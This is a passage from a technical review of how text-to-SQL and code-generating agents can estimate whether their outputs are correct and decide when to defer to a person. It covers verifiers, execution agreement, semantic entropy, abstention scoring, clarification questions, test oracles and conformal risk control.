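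Venkat and Anjali tested a case like this, in which GPT-5.1 both answered the questions and estimated whether its answers were right. The estimate alone gave mixed results. Averaging it with the agreement between the results of five attempts gave an AUROC of 0.84 on Spider, compared with 0.75 for agreement alone. The gain was smaller when they used the benchmark's own rule for marking answers. In Richardson's study, adding text agreement to GPT-4o's verdict brought no gain (0.754, against 0.770 for the verdict alone). It is therefore unclear whether a verifier and agreement are worth combining.

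### Why a second verifier helps

Suppose two verifiers each wrongly approve 30% of faulty queries. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only 9% of faulty queries (0.3 × 0.3). If they always make the same mistakes, both approve 30%, and the second verifier catches no faulty queries that the first missed.

GPT-4o and Claude fall between these extremes. The correlation between their scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean the scores always rise and fall together. Some correlation is bound to occur, because two good verifiers should both give higher scores to correct queries. If the scores followed bell curves, two verifiers that each had an AUROC of 0.77 and made unrelated mistakes would have a combined AUROC of about 0.85. The actual combined figure was 0.82, so the two models probably share some mistakes.

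The combined score was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for Claude. The comparison slightly favours the combined score, because Richardson fitted a curve to combine the two scores, much as in Platt scaling, but did not adjust the individual scores. Fitting a curve to GPT-4o's score alone would presumably have removed much of its calibration error too.

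### Training a verifier

Running a small trained verifier on every query is cheaper than calling a large model. Richardson trained several on 6,400 queries marked right or wrong. On databases that appeared in the training data, their AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.80, about as good as GPT-4o's. When Richardson left one database out of the training data at a time and tested the verifiers on it, their average AUROC fell to about 0.66.

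The likely cause is that the verifiers had learned patterns specific to each database, such as which columns tend to appear in right answers, instead of how to check a query's logic. A larger model didn't help, and adding 20 more databases raised the AUROC only to 0.68. Training a small verifier on a stronger model's written explanations made it worse.

Part of the fall may come from how Richardson averaged the scores. GPT-4o, which had no special training, had an AUROC of 0.77 when all the questions were pooled but 0.71 when Richardson averaged its AUROCs for each database. Pooling rewards a verifier for recognising that one database is harder than another. If the 0.77 to 0.80 for the trained verifiers came from pooled questions, a fairer comparison would show a smaller drop. GPT-4o still did better than the trained verifiers on every database they hadn't seen.

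An agent that always works on the same database doesn't have this problem. With a target of at most 20% errors, one of the small trained verifiers let the system answer 21% of questions on familiar databases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 1% for text agreement. So the shop could do well with its own verifier, if someone marks enough of its past queries.

### Confidence after self-correction

Many agents review their own work before they act. Richardson tested whether this review could replace a separate verifier by giving each query back to GPT-4o-mini, which could revise it and then had to state its confidence. Accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%. Stated confidence averaged 0.97 and was at least 0.9 for 99% of the queries, so a rule to act at 90% confidence would have let nearly all of them through, and more than half of those would have been wrong.

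The AUROC was 0.64, lower than for text agreement among the original queries, and the ECE was 0.50. This may be because the model gives its confidence just after fixing every fault it could find, so any remaining faults are ones it has already missed.

### What the best score allows an agent to do

For deferral, we need to know how many queries an agent could run without asking anyone and how many of those would be wrong. The table gives Richardson's results on the 400 test questions for a score that combined all the signals.

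| Highest error rate allowed when choosing the threshold | Share of questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

With text agreement alone, no threshold met any of the three targets.

The middle row means that out of 1,000 similar questions, the agent would answer 270 by itself and get about 65 of them wrong. It would pass the other 730 to a person, including roughly 250 for which it had written a correct query. If it answered all 1,000 itself, it would get about 550 wrong.

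That improvement might be good enough for an analyst who wants quick draft figures and will check the query before relying on them. It could also help a reviewer decide which queries to read first. But it wouldn't justify letting an agent close accounts or issue refunds on its own, because about one command in four would be wrong. Even the strictest threshold left 14% errors, on only about 36 questions, so no setting came close to the 5% limit that the rule "act if at least 95% sure" is meant to guarantee. Combining GPT-4o and Claude gives good calibration, but that doesn't mean many queries will get a high probability.

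Using a better model to write the queries can matter more than using a better confidence score. On Spider, Venkat and Anjali's system withheld some of GPT-5.1's answers and showed others with a warning, based mainly on how much the results of five attempts agreed. A grading model judged 95.7% of the answers shown without a warning to be right. That meets the 95% rule, but 92.6% of all GPT-5.1's answers were already right.

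### Whole programs

The evidence on programs is less consistent. *Functional Entropy* compared whole-output scores for five OpenAI and Google models on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the code is correct | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
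| Similarity of text and structure among samples (CodeBLEU) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | Not available |
| Share of samples that another model judges to do the same thing | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |

In the last row, a model compares programs with each other instead of with the request. For each problem, the model under test wrote one main program and ten more samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of the ten would give the same outputs as the main program for every valid input. This method allows for the same program being written in different ways, and it doesn't require running any code. When Gemini grouped programs together, it was nearly always right, but it also separated many equivalent SQL queries. Five samples worked almost as well as ten.

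Verifiers can also do much worse. Rathnasuriya and Yang found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 when a model estimated whether short functions would pass their tests. When the models that wrote the code could abstain, they didn't reliably do so on programs that failed.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem and then judge each program with a single "Yes" or "No". The models' balanced accuracy was between 57% and 74%. This measure averages the share of good programs accepted and the share of bad programs rejected, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen was too lenient on BigCodeBench, where it accepted 72% of its programs although only 40% passed the tests. On a set of programming-contest problems, gpt-oss was too strict, accepting 45% when 80% passed.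 Neither model could reason before answering, which lowered gpt-oss's accuracy.

The probability of "Yes" looks more useful. Its AUROC was about 0.76 for Qwen on contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. But this figure pools programs for different problems, so a model can score well just by giving lower probabilities to programs for harder problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, the AUROC was 0.63. An agent could use the score to decide which tasks to hand over, but it would gain much less by writing ten programs and keeping the one with the highest score.

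As in Richardson's study, the trained classifiers did worse on material unlike their training data. A small classifier that used Qwen's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.88 for programs in the language it was trained on and 0.79 for programs in other languages. For gpt-oss, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.69, which was no better than using the model's probability of "Yes" without any training.

### Requests that have no right answer

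All these tests assume that a right output exists, but users also ask for things that a database can't provide. In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the average attendance capacity for a set of shows. The database recorded attendance but not capacity. The system they tested averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4, which looks like a good answer.

In TrustSQL, half of the test questions are unanswerable. Some refer to a column that doesn't exist, some need knowledge from outside the database, and others ask for something that SQL can't do. A system gets 1 point for a correct query or for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and 0 for abstaining on an answerable one. It loses c points for a wrong query or for any query in reply to an unanswerable question. The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage.

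For example, suppose there are 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions.

| System | Right queries | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Wrong or impossible queries | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40% | −560% |
| Sometimes abstains | 28 | 47 | 20 | 5 | 75% | 25% |
| Never answers | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

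The system that sometimes abstains scores best when mistakes carry no penalty. With a penalty of 10, its five mistakes make it score worse than a system that never answers. TrustSQL's harshest setting makes the penalty, c, equal to the number of questions, so a single mistake outweighs all the correct answers.

The penalty, c, also implies a confidence threshold. If a question is certainly answerable and the query has a probability p of being right, running it scores p − c(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Running the query is worthwhile only if p is greater than c ÷ (c + 1). A penalty of 10 gives a threshold of 91%, and the 95% rule corresponds to a penalty of 19.

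The best systems in 2024 had trouble scoring higher than a system that never answers. The most careful one used GPT-3.5 to write queries and GPT-4o to check both the questions and the queries. With a penalty of 10, it scored 51%, 46%, 47% and −42% on the four datasets, compared with 50% for never answering. On the dataset where it scored 51%, it wrote correct queries for only 9% of the answerable questions, while GPT-3.5 without checks did so for 82%. These models are long out of date, but the scoring method still makes it easy to see when a system looks safe only because it rarely answers.

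### Requests with more than one meaning

TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous requests, where an output can be right under one reading and wrong under another. The shop's request didn't make clear whether to close the account of the customer who registered last Tuesday and hasn't ordered yet. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shop wants to keep such accounts open, and a 95% chance that the agent's command does this correctly. If the shop wants them closed, the command is wrong. The command then has a 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% chance of being right.

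Checking the SQL more thoroughly could raise this to 60% at most. Asking the shop one question could raise it to about 95%, if the agent can write either version equally well. A command could also score 57% when the request has only one possible meaning, but then asking the user would not help.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, try to measure doubt about the request separately from doubt about the model. Their method looks at the values that a tool call needs and at how many of them the request leaves open:

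1. The model lists the tool calls that the request could mean and marks any missing value as unknown.
2. Each value gets a certainty. This is 1 if the request settles the value, 1/k if there are k possible values, and close to zero if the possibilities are unlimited. Multiplying these gives the certainty of the whole call.
3. The model suggests questions. The value of a question is the expected certainty of the best call after the user's reply, minus the certainty of the best call now.
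4. The agent subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same value.
5. If the best remaining question is worth enough, the agent asks it. Otherwise it makes the call.

One of their examples is a request to call "Alex from work". The user's contacts include two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the certainty is 1 and no question is needed. Another request is to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. Each possible call has a certainty of 0.5, and the answer to "home or work?" would raise this to 1, so the benefit of asking is 0.5. With Suri and colleagues' settings, asking about the same value again would add a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the benefit.

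The method was tested with a simulated user and tools for documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. On ambiguous requests, an agent based on GPT-4o got 60% of its tool calls completely right and asked 1.4 questions per task. The best alternative got 56% completely right and asked 2.6 questions. The main benefit was fewer questions, and 40% of the calls were still at least partly wrong. The agent also asked about one question per task when the request was already clear.

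The method doesn't fully separate the two kinds of doubt, because the model decides which values are missing. If the model overlooks a second meaning and fills in a value itself, the certainty is 1 and the agent asks nothing. This could easily happen at the shop, where the agent's command has a definite date and no visible gap. The method also treats all possible values as equally likely, even if most users would mean the same one.

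The value of a question also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent ask only when the expected benefit of the answer is greater than the burden on the user. Under this rule, a 10% doubt might not justify asking which of two similar films to suggest, but it would justify asking before closing somebody's account.

A simpler way to separate the two doubts is to ask the agent for two numbers. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents state how confident they were in their next action and, separately, how much information was missing from the request. If the second number was above a threshold, the agent asked the user. Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, and scored them by F1, which is high only if an agent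 asks in most of the cases where it should and seldom asks when it needn't. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than for agents that stated a single confidence number. Both numbers are still self-reported, though, so a missing detail that the agent doesn't notice is unlikely to raise the second one.

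## What does running the code add?

Most of the scores described so far need only the text of a query or program. An agent that runs the code can also check whether it finishes without an error, whether the result looks plausible, and whether other attempts at the same request give the same result. These checks differ greatly in how well they predict correctness, though people often group them together as "execution feedback".

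### Running without an error

A database rejects a query that misspells a keyword or names a column that doesn't exist, so an error is strong evidence of a mistake, but a lack of errors is only weak evidence that the query is right.

In Richardson's study, this signal had an AUROC of 0.50. The scored query was the one the model had written most often, and a model probably won't often repeat a query with an invented column. If nearly every query passes the test, passing it is about as informative as the constant score in the ten-query example.

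### A plausible result

An agent can also check the code's output. An average customer age of 212 is clearly wrong, and an empty table is suspicious. In BIRD tests by Venkat and Anjali, answers based on an empty result were right only 6.5% of the time in one run and 3.2% in another.

They predicted that such answers on Spider would be at least 30 percentage points less accurate than average. In fact, 73.0% of them were right, compared with 92.6% of all answers, a gap of 19.6 points. For some Spider questions, an empty table may be the correct answer. For example, a shop that searches for unpaid orders over £10,000 may have none.

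Venkat and Anjali also planted errors in correct answers to test more specific checks. These looked for missing tables, joins between columns with few values in common, placeholder codes such as −1 treated as real values, and numbers in the written answer that did not appear in any returned row. The checks caught all 60 planted errors of each kind.

Real errors were much harder to catch. On Spider, the full set of checks, including some judgements by a model, removed 166 answers from the group the system would show without a warning, and 157 of them were correct. Most of a current model's wrong answers probably look reasonable, like the shop's "UPDATE 1840".

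### Agreement between results

Execution agreement is the share of sampled queries or programs that give the same result when run. For queries, the calculation has four steps:

1. Have the model write several queries for the same request, with some randomness so that they can differ.
2. Run each query on the same database.
3. Put queries with the same result in one group, and put each query that fails in a group of its own.
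4. Take the share of queries in the largest group, or calculate the entropy over all the groups.

Suppose ten queries fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The share of the largest group is 0.7. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

where pᵢ is the share of queries in group i and a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Researchers call it semantic entropy, because each group is meant to stand for one meaning, however the model worded it. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same largest share but a higher entropy of 0.94, because the other three queries don't agree with each other either.

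The entropy is 0.80 whether the agent uses one of the seven matching queries or the one that matched none of the others. The share is calculated for the query the agent will use, so it is 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Venkat and Anjali found that using the share instead of the entropy changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, because the answer they scored was rarely outside a large group.

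Somebody also has to define "the same result". Venkat and Anjali allowed extra columns, so a list of names matches a list of names with customer numbers. A list of customer numbers alone also matches the combined list, but not the list of names. With a rule like this, the groups can depend on the order in which results are compared.

As with agreement in text, all ten attempts can make the same mistake. If the shop's agent wrote ten differently worded commands that all skip customers with an empty date, the share would be 1 and the entropy zero, although every command would be wrong.

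Venkat and Anjali describe a similar case at a government organisation that keeps records of hazardous materials. When asked how much water was used, their system added up the weight of stored products that contain water. The organisation's experts define usage as the amount issued from the store, and the system would not have discovered that definition however many more times it tried.

### Comparing programs

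A query has one result on a given database, but a function can return a different result for every input. To compare functions, one can run them all on the same test inputs and group those whose outputs all match. This can put functions that behave differently in the same group. For example, a function that doubles a number and one that squares it agree on 0 and 2, so a test with only those inputs would not separate them.

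Symbolic execution tries to avoid this problem by running each function on a symbol, such as x, that stands for any input. It records what the function would return and under what conditions. A solver then looks for a value of x that makes the two functions return different results, such as 3 in this example.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) used symbolic execution to group five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Two programs went in the same group if the solver found no difference between them within ten seconds, so a program that was hard to analyse could count as agreeing with the others.

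Unlike ordinary entropy, the paper's formula also adds up −ln p for the groups without weighting each term by p, so the split of 7, 2 and 1 would score 4.27 instead of 0.80. Small groups therefore add more to the score than large ones, and the score mostly reflects the number of groups.

One paper tested an abstention rule on programs written by GPT-3.5, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests. The rule correctly chose whether to accept or abstain in 81.2% of cases when it weighted programs by their token probabilities, and in 77.8% when it weighted them equally. A rule based on token probabilities alone was right in 36.5% of cases. This is a very weak baseline, because one of two fixed policies, always accepting or always abstaining, must be right at least half the time.

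Sharma and David also report that the rule accepted a wrong program in 0.01% of cases. That can't be a percentage of problems, because one mistake among LiveCodeBench's 831 problems would be 0.12%. The figure is probably the fraction 0.01, or 1%. That would still be a low error rate, but the model is old, and Sharma and David had removed some of the wrong programs to make the test set more balanced.

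Running programs on test inputs has worked better than symbolic execution in later studies. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, compared the two methods on LiveCodeBench and found that entropy tracked correctness much more closely when they grouped programs by test results. Symbolic execution often ran out of time on complex programs, and it could explore impossible inputs, such as an array with a negative length.

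#### How far apart the programs are

Grouping treats two programs that differ on one input out of ten like two that differ on all ten. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, take the size of the difference into account. Their main score is

D = Σ pᵢ dᵢ, summed over the groups that don't contain the chosen program,

where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i and dᵢ is the share of test inputs on which that group's output differs from the chosen program's. Crashes get slightly different weights.

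In the earlier split of 7, 2 and 1, the chosen program is one of the seven. If the pair differs from the chosen program on one input in ten and the single program differs from it on every input, D is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. If all three programs outside the group of seven differ from it on every input, D is 0.3.

With ten programs and ten inputs per LiveCodeBench problem, the score had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, compared with 0.53 to 0.74 for three earlier methods. The four models included Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 83% of the problems on its first attempt, so the score also works for a fairly strong model. Using up to 1,000 inputs didn't improve the AUROC, and three programs with three inputs each still gave 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini.

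An agent would probably do somewhat worse on a new request, because He et al. made their test inputs by altering the benchmark's own, which the agent wouldn't have. When they generated inputs from scratch, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

It fell further, to 0.67, on BigCodeBench, where programs can have side effects or use random numbers, and several outputs may be right. Requiring identical outputs was too strict there, so He and colleagues grouped programs by which conditions in the task description they met. BigCodeBench tasks are more like an agent's usual work than contest problems are.

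#### Adding a second model

Wei and colleagues measured how often a model repeats the same mistake. They had two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each write six programs per problem for easy LiveCodeBench problems, and looked at the problems where at least three programs were wrong. In 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, at least five of the six programs were wrong in the same way. When three of the six programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%.

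They therefore calculated the entropy over programs from two models. The table shows what share of the correct programs the system could accept with the threshold set to let through 5% of the wrong ones. Each problem always had twelve programs.

| Main model | Second model | Main model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
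| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% |

Suppose Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B produce 60 correct programs and 40 wrong ones. The system would accept 43 correct programs and 2 wrong ones, an error rate of about 4%, which would satisfy the 95% rule. If Qwen3-8B alone produced the same numbers of correct and wrong programs, the system would accept 24 correct ones and 2 wrong ones, an error rate of about 8%.

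These results are encouraging, but contest problems have one right behaviour for each input, and Wei and colleagues seem to have set the thresholds on the same problems they report results for. A second model doesn't always help. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B left the correlation between entropy and correctness almost unchanged, perhaps because models from one family share more of their mistakes.

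#### Running the tests themselves

An agent learns much more from running a program if the agent has tests with known right answers. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) let three small models rewrite their programs up to five times. When the models kept rewriting until the tests passed, accuracy rose by 6 to 26 percentage points on short functions and 8 to 20 points on BigCodeBench. But accuracy fell in five of six cases when rewriting depended on a low-compute estimate of semantic entropy.

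The comparison gives the tests an advantage, because they determined both when to stop and whether the final program counted as correct. But the fall in accuracy is a useful warning that an uncertain program may still be right, and that the next attempt may replace it with a wrong one.

### Why studies of SQL disagree

Dave and colleagues recommend execution agreement for text-to-SQL when an operator needs high assurance and has the resources to run the queries. This fits the results of Entezari Maleki and colleagues, who found it the best signal that doesn't require token probabilities. In Richardson's study, however, execution agreement did worse than agreement in text (0.613 against 0.675).

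The two rankings don't directly conflict, because Entezari Maleki and colleagues didn't test agreement in text. They compared execution agreement with stated confidence, self-checks, and two looser kinds of similarity between queries. However, for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, they found an AUROC of 0.763 for execution agreement, far above Richardson's 0.613.

A difference in models can't explain this gap, since both studies used the same model. Easier questions probably don't explain it either. Richardson used only 800 of BIRD's questions, but Entezari Maleki and colleagues got a lower AUROC on Spider (0.718), the easier benchmark. Their main results leave out queries that fail to run, but this matters little. For GPT-3.5 on BIRD, including those queries lowered execution agreement only from 0.674 to 0.670.

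A more likely explanation is that the studies differed in which queries they scored. Richardson scored only the most common query for each question. Entezari Maleki and colleagues seem to have scored several for each question, because their breakdown of BIRD by query length covers 7,214 queries for 1,533 questions.

Scoring all five queries makes the task easier because it adds many easy cases. For example, if four queries agree and the fifth doesn't, the fifth gets a low score and is usually wrong. Scoring only the most common query removes these cases. An agent would normally run that query, so Richardson's lower figure is probably the better guide to what an operator can expect.

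Comparing text can work better than comparing results. Running the queries helps identify different wordings of the same query, but two queries with different logic can also return the same result by chance, especially if the result is a small number or an empty table. In Richardson's data, these chance matches may have done more harm than identifying rewordings did good.

#### The preregistered Spider study

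Venkat and Anjali's study of October 2026 adds a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, and a test planned in advance. They audited a confidence score from their own company's product, which combined agreement among five attempts with a long list of checks. They found on BIRD that agreement provided nearly all the useful information, so they wrote a new rule based mainly on agreement. They fixed the rule, its thresholds and four predictions before generating any Spider answers.

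Their main prediction held. The new rule had an AUROC of 0.725 on Spider, compared with 0.566 for the old score, and it withheld 8.8% of correct answers, down from 49.0%. But agreement alone did at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.749. The table shows how many answers were wrong at each level of agreement. The BIRD figures come from a later run that they hadn't registered in advance.

| Attempts with the same result as the answer shown | Spider: answers | Spider: wrong | BIRD: answers | BIRD: wrong |
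|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | 889 | 40 (4.5%) | 1,077 | 107 (9.9%) |
| 3 of 5 | 34 | 7 (20.6%) | 130 | 35 (26.9%) |
| 2 or fewer | 60 | 26 (43.3%) | 217 | 107 (49.3%) |

Low agreement was a useful warning, since nearly half of those answers were wrong, but many wrong answers also had high agreement. On Spider, at least four of the five attempts agreed on 40 of the 73 wrong answers, so a rule that deferred only when fewer than four agreed would have missed more than half of the mistakes. On BIRD, the same rule would have missed 107 of 249.

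These figures depend on what counts as wrong. The labels come from another model, GPT-5.4, which accepted answers that differed from the reference only in form. Under the benchmarks' own rule, which requires the same result as the reference query, the AUROC for agreement fell from 0.749 to 0.651 on Spider and from 0.739 to 0.690 on BIRD. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with the model's labels on all of them, but ten answers are too few to establish that the labels are reliable.

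The test also had weaknesses that preregistration couldn't fix. Venkat and Anjali had said they would need 100 wrong answers for a precise result and got only 73. They lost the software that generated the original answers and had to rebuild it before the Spider test.

As with programs, a second model helped. Venkat and Anjali asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 each Spider question once. Its result differed from GPT-5.1's for 28% of the answers, and GPT-5.1 was right on only 81% of those. Using this comparison to break ties in agreement raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800, and a smaller gain remained under the stricter rule. One answer from another model may therefore help more than a sixth from the same model, though they didn't test that directly.

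### How results change an agent's stated confidence

Agents also see the results of their actions, which can change the confidence they state. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, with tools that can verify reasoning, such as a code interpreter. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after training to use one. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

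| Tool and questions | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code: MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while a program can fail or return a result that contradicts the model's reasoning.

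Running code has a modest effect, and the model remains badly overconfident, at 87% sure of its wrong answers. The study used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference between the two tools. Merely telling the model to use code lowered its accuracy on all three sets of mathematics problems, including a drop from 63% to 49% on MATH-500. Some of its lost confidence may therefore have come from programs that visibly failed.

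Xuan and colleagues classify SQL as a verification tool, but they didn't test it. A database query could equally count as search, because it fetches information and usually returns something that looks relevant. Some direct evidence comes from Entezari Maleki and colleagues, who compared a model's stated confidence with and without up to 1,000 rows of the query's result. For GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, seeing the result cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.30 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.63. It changed almost nothing for GPT-3.5. Query results can therefore reduce overconfidence, but they don't make stated confidence a good way to find errors.

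Training can help more. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that rose with confidence when an answer was right and fell with the square of confidence when it was wrong. This kind of training cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68% across the rewards and models they tried.

### When running the code is already the action

Nearly all of this evidence comes from code that is safe to run and discard. Venkat and Anjali gave their model read-only access to the database, so it could run five attempts at a question without changing anything. The main drawbacks were the time and computing required, with a median of about 15 seconds per Spider question.

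The shop's agent can't measure execution agreement this way, because running its UPDATE closes the accounts. As a partial substitute, it can turn each sampled command into a SELECT with the same condition and compare the lists of customers the queries return. This could reveal that two of ten commands include the customers who never ordered, but not that the trigger would send e-mails.

To compare the actual effects, the agent would have to run each command in a transaction and roll it back before trying the next one. If the trigger sends its e-mails immediately, ten attempts could leave some customers with ten notices about an account that is still open. For a command like this, the agent needs to use a copy of the system that can't send e-mail and reset that copy after each attempt.

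## Who decides that an execution result was correct?

Every error rate and AUROC so far depends on labels that mark each output right or wrong. The source of these labels is called the oracle. In text-to-SQL, the oracle is usually a reference query run on the benchmark's one database, and for programs it is usually a set of tests. Both kinds of oracle make mistakes, which carry over into any confidence score calibrated on their labels.

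### Same rows, different meaning

Suppose the shop wants a list of customers who haven't ordered in 2026. Query A uses the agent's original condition, `last_order_date < '2026-01-01'`. Query B uses `(last_order_date >= '2026-01-01') IS NOT TRUE`, which also includes customers who have never ordered. If every customer in the database has ordered at least once, the two queries return the same names.

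| Customer | Last order | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2025-03-14 | Listed | Listed |
| Ben | 2026-05-02 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cleo | 2024-11-30 | Listed | Listed |

On a database with a customer who registered but never bought anything, they differ.

| Customer | Last order | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2025-03-14 | Listed | Listed |
| Ben | 2026-05-02 | Not listed | Not listed |
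| Dev | (empty) | Not listed | Listed |

If B is the reference query, an oracle that uses only the first database will mark A as right.

No procedure can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they would return the same result on all possible databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed comparing them on a small suite of databases instead:

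1. Take the reference query and write near misses by changing one thing at a time, such as `>= 34` to `> 34`. They generated 94 near misses per query on average.
2. Generate 1,000 random databases, and include values close to those in the query, such as ages of 34 and 35.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference query from a near miss that the databases kept so far do not.
4. Count the agent's query as right only if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in the suite.

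A single database failed to separate 5% of the near misses, while the 1,000 random databases failed to separate less than 1%. Spider's leaderboard adopted this measure in 2020, but studies of execution agreement still generally use one database.

### From labels to a guarantee

Some systems use labels to set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the conformal prediction that Chen and colleagues used for choosing tables. Their method keeps an average loss below a chosen limit α. For a system that can abstain, it works like this:

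1. Collect a calibration set of n questions, and have the oracle label the system's answers.
2. Define the loss as 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains.
3. For each possible confidence threshold, calculate the average loss R on the calibration set.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which n ÷ (n + 1) × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. If there is none, abstain on everything.

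With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the condition becomes (wrong answers + 1) ÷ 100 ≤ 0.10, so the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers. The extra 1 allows for the system also getting the next question wrong, which would make at most 10 wrong answers in 100 questions. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 10%.

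This limit holds for any model and any confidence score. A poor score makes the system abstain more often. However, the limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so a particular calibration set can do worse. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%.

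The guarantee limits the average loss over all questions, but most operators have in mind selective risk, the error rate among the questions the system answers. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 50 and gets 10 of those wrong. Its average loss is 10%, because the 50 abstentions count as zero, so it meets a 10% limit. Its selective risk is 20%, because 10 of its 50 answers are wrong. The rule "act if at least 95% sure" is about selective risk, which is also the error rate experienced by a user who sees only the answers.

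The same procedure can't simply take selective risk as its loss. It relies on the loss never going up as the threshold goes up, which is true of the number of wrong answers but not of their share. If the single most confident answer is wrong, the strictest threshold has a selective risk of 100%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves a weaker guarantee, in which the share of wrong answers stays below

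α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K ÷ (n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when any one example is removed, averaged over many samples of data. With a limit of 10%, 999 calibration questions and K = 5, the bound is 10.9%. Scores that rank answers well tend to have a small K. Other methods limit other quantities, and *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as different targets, not as stronger and weaker versions of one guarantee.

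A strict limit can also force a system to abstain often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that a system that gets a share μ of all cases wrong must abstain on at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of them to bring selective risk down to α. GPT-4o-mini got 54.9% of the questions wrong in Richardson's study. To get no more than 5% of its answers wrong, it would have had to abstain on at least 53% of the questions, even with a score that ranked every answer perfectly.

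### One database or many

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a guarantee depends on the oracle in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. They used the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider that covers 19 databases. Four models specialised in SQL wrote 50 queries for each question. The system answered with a query from the largest group of matching results and used execution agreement as its confidence score. Conformal risk control set the threshold on half of the questions, with a 10% risk limit, and the other half served as the test. They repeated this with 200 random splits and three sets of samples per model.

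The groups and the calibration labels came from the benchmark's own databases, as in most earlier studies. Liu and colleagues then re-marked the same answers using Zhong and colleagues' suite, which adds 24 to 59 databases for each original one. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all test questions.

| Model | Marked on one database | Marked on the suite | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
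| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.81% | 20.04% | 10.23 |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.48% | 18.99% | 9.51 |
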